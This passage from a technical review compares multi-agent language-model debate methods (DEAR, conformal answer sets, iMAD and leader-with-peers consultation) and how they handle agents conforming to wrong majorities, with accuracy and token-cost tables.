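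The two rates also don't measure whether the vote improves, since a lone agent that joins the majority leaves the result unchanged. A correct lone agent that keeps its answer helps the group only if it later persuades another agent, as in the physics example. On GSM8K, DEAR cut the harmful rate by more than 30 points, but accuracy rose by only half a point, or two questions out of 400. The large gains on MATH-500 and TruthfulQA must come partly from changes that neither rate counts, such as members of a wrong majority changing their answers.

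The paper doesn't give the number of cases behind each rate. On GSM8K there can't have been many, since plain debate ended with only 26 wrong answers. The paper also tests a version of DEAR in which agents don't read their peers' responses, but it reports neither rate for that version, so agents might have made some of the changes it counts as conformity without any peer influence.

DEAR averaged 72.3% over the four maths benchmarks, compared with 65.2% for a vote without debate among the same three agents and 65.3% for plain debate, and it used about a third of plain debate's tokens. With GPT-4o-mini, the controllers worked less well on a kind of question they had not trained on. DEAR scored 76.0% on TruthfulQA when they had trained on maths and 83.5% when they had trained on other factual questions, compared with 72.0% for plain debate.

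Wu and colleagues argue that selecting responses by confidence may worsen conformity, because models are often confident in wrong answers. Their own table only partly supports this. CortexDebate had a lower harmful rate than plain debate on all four benchmarks, though its agents missed corrections on two of them. The criticism better fits another system, which selects responses by the probability the model assigns to their wording. That system raised the harmful rate from 51.4% to 70.9% on MATH-500 and from 22.5% to 62.5% on ARC-Challenge, but lowered it on the other two benchmarks.

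### Withholding a doubtful answer

A group that can't tell which side is right can decline to answer. Wang and colleagues do this by keeping a set of plausible answers to each question. If the set holds one answer, the system acts on it, and if it holds several, the system passes the question and the remaining answers to a person.

The set comes with a statistical guarantee. Suppose a group wants the set to contain the right answer for at least 80% of questions, and it has debated nine practice questions with known answers. For each option, the group averaged the probabilities its agents gave. The right answers received averages of 95, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 45, 30 and 20%. The method takes the second lowest, 30%, as its cutoff. On a new question, the set contains every option with an average of at least 30%.

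If the new question is drawn from the same kind of questions, the average for its right answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It falls below the cutoff only if it is the lowest or second lowest, which happens two times in ten. The set therefore contains the right answer 80% of the time, even if the agents' probabilities are badly calibrated. In general, with *n* practice questions and a tolerated miss rate α, the cutoff is the *k*th highest average, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

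Suppose that three agents then give these probabilities on the concert question, where the right answer is 40.

| | 40 | 38 | Other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Agent 2 | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Agent 3 | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Average | 40% | 55% | 5% |

A majority vote would return 38. The set contains both 38 and 40, so the question goes to a person who can see that 40 is still a candidate. But if agent 1 conforms during the debate and also puts 10% on 40, the average for 40 falls to about 12%. With the same cutoff, the set contains only 38, and the system acts on the wrong answer.

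Wang and colleagues average the agents' probabilities with equal weights. Giving more weight to more confident agents, those whose probabilities were concentrated on few options, changed accuracy by only 0.4 points on average.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over many questions, so fewer than 95% of the answers may be right in a given subject area or among those the system acts on alone. It also holds only for a debate round chosen in advance. It doesn't cover a system that acts as soon as any round leaves a single answer, though this is how one would want to use it. Wang and colleagues report results for that policy separately.

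The target was 95%, with a separate cutoff for each subject and round. Each question had ten options. The next table gives the cutoff and the size of the set after the last round. The next two columns show the results when the system acted as soon as the set narrowed to a single answer. The last column shows the accuracy of an alternative rule, which acts as soon as all the agents agree. Each accuracy column covers only the questions that its rule settled before the last round.

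| Subject | Cutoff | Average options in the set | Answered without a person | Accuracy of these answers | Accuracy when acting on unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26% | 1.01 | 98.2% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| Physics | 2.7% | 1.27 | 87.2% | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Engineering | 0.5% | 3.84 | 52.6% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Law | 0.3% | 6.91 | 6.2% | 90.0% | 67.9% |

On law questions, the agents often agreed confidently on wrong answers, so the right answer sometimes had almost no probability. To include the right answer 95% of the time, the method had to keep every option with an average probability of at least 0.3%. The resulting sets held about seven of the ten options, which gives a person little help. At a target of 99%, the sets often included nearly all ten.

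In maths, the method flagged only about one in nine unanimous errors under the same guarantee, although it flagged most unanimous errors overall. The agents were unanimously wrong on 35 of 676 maths questions, or 5.2%. A 95% target allows about that many errors, so the system could meet it while acting on almost every vote. The guarantee therefore did not protect correct minorities that gave in during maths debates.

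Withholding the majority answer loses the most correct answers when the agents are usually right but unsure. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the method flagged 90.8% of the unanimous wrong answers but also 74.2% of the unanimous right ones.

### Skipping the debate

A group can also keep a right answer by not debating it. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) compared one agent's answers with the results of a full debate. The last column of the table adds the answers that debate corrected to the single agent's accuracy, giving the score a system would get if it debated only the questions where debate helps.

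| Benchmark | One agent | Debate on every question | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Debate only where it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 76.6% | 81.9% | 11.9% | 6.6% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 89.5% | 6.9% | 4.2% | 93.7% |
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 76.4% | 19.1% | 14.0% | 90.4% |

Debating every question used four to six times as many tokens as a single answer on these benchmarks. On GSM8K, debate changed the outcome of a third of the questions for a gain of five points.

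iMAD tries to pick out the questions worth debating from one agent's response. The agent answers, argues for a plausible alternative, and then states its confidence in each. A program extracts 41 features from this text, including hedging words, contrasts and measures of readability, and a small neural network turns them into a score along with the stated confidence. The system starts a debate only if the score is below a cutoff. Fan and colleagues report that this saved up to 92% of tokens and improved accuracy by up to 13.5% relative to the methods they compared it with.

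iMAD doesn't rely on confidence alone because wrong answers often had high scores, sometimes higher than right answers did. But it still skips debate on answers that are confident and wrong. A high score is supposed to mean that an answer is either right or one that debate can't fix, since a coherent but mistaken argument is hard to correct that way. The training labels record only whether the first answer was right, not whether a debate would have corrected it, so the network can't learn directly which mistakes debate can't fix.

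Whether they are depends on who would join the debate. Copies of the same model may well repeat the mistake, while a different model may answer correctly. By skipping the debate, iMAD also skips the other agents' blind answers, so there is no correct minority to overrule.

### Sure answers that nobody checks

Yoa and colleagues use token probabilities to decide when their leader should consult a peer. The leader counts as unsure if any token of its final answer has too low a probability, or if the probability at any token is spread too widely over the alternatives. One peer then challenges the answer, and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, another peer supports it, and an expert model may follow. The process ends as soon as the leader no longer counts as unsure, even if a peer has just persuaded it to adopt a wrong answer.

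The table gives accuracy on maths problems. The vote uses seven answers, and the debate has three agents.

| Problems and model | One agent | Vote | Debate | Leader with peers when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.0% | 86.4% | 74.8% | 87.2% |
| MATH-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 73.0% | 73.8% | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| Hardest MATH problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.7% | 56.7% | 56.0% | 57.1% |
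| Hardest MATH problems, GPT-4.1-mini | 79.8% | 84.7% | 86.4% | 86.6% |

The leader matched or slightly beat the vote while using far fewer tokens. On MATH-500 with Gemini, it used about 1,100 tokens per question, compared with 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for the debate. GPT-4.1-mini scored higher on the hardest problems than on the mixed set, so something other than difficulty must have affected the scores.

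To test the signal, Yoa and colleagues grouped 2,000 answers to MATH-500 by the probability of their least likely answer token. Answers below 0.50 were right 50.9% of the time, and answers at 0.99 or above were right 85.5% of the time. The signal is useful, but about one in seven answers in the top group was wrong, and under this scheme no peer would see those errors. This may be partly because the probabilities cover only the final answer, which may follow from mistaken reasoning, as with the option letters in Hao and colleagues' experiment.

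Their proof that consulting peers helps does not cover these answers. It shows that accuracy rises by at least *P* × ρ × δ, where *P* is the share of questions on which the leader is unsure, ρ is the chance that a consulted peer has a sound right answer, and δ is how much such a peer raises the leader's chance of being right. If the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, half of the consultations include such a peer, and each of those consultations raises the leader's chance by 20 percentage points, accuracy rises by at least 3 points. Questions on which the leader is sure but wrong add nothing to this gain. The proof also assumes that consulting peers does no harm on average when none of them has the right answer, which is doubtful given how often agents in other debates dropped right answers for wrong ones.

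A vote among several leaders can restore some of the missing dissent. When Yoa and colleagues ran the procedure five times on MATH-500 with Gemini and took a vote, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 88.0%, and the runs used about as many tokens as the vote over seven ordinary answers. A leader that is confident but wrong can then be outvoted, unless most of the other runs make the same mistake, as copies of one model often do.
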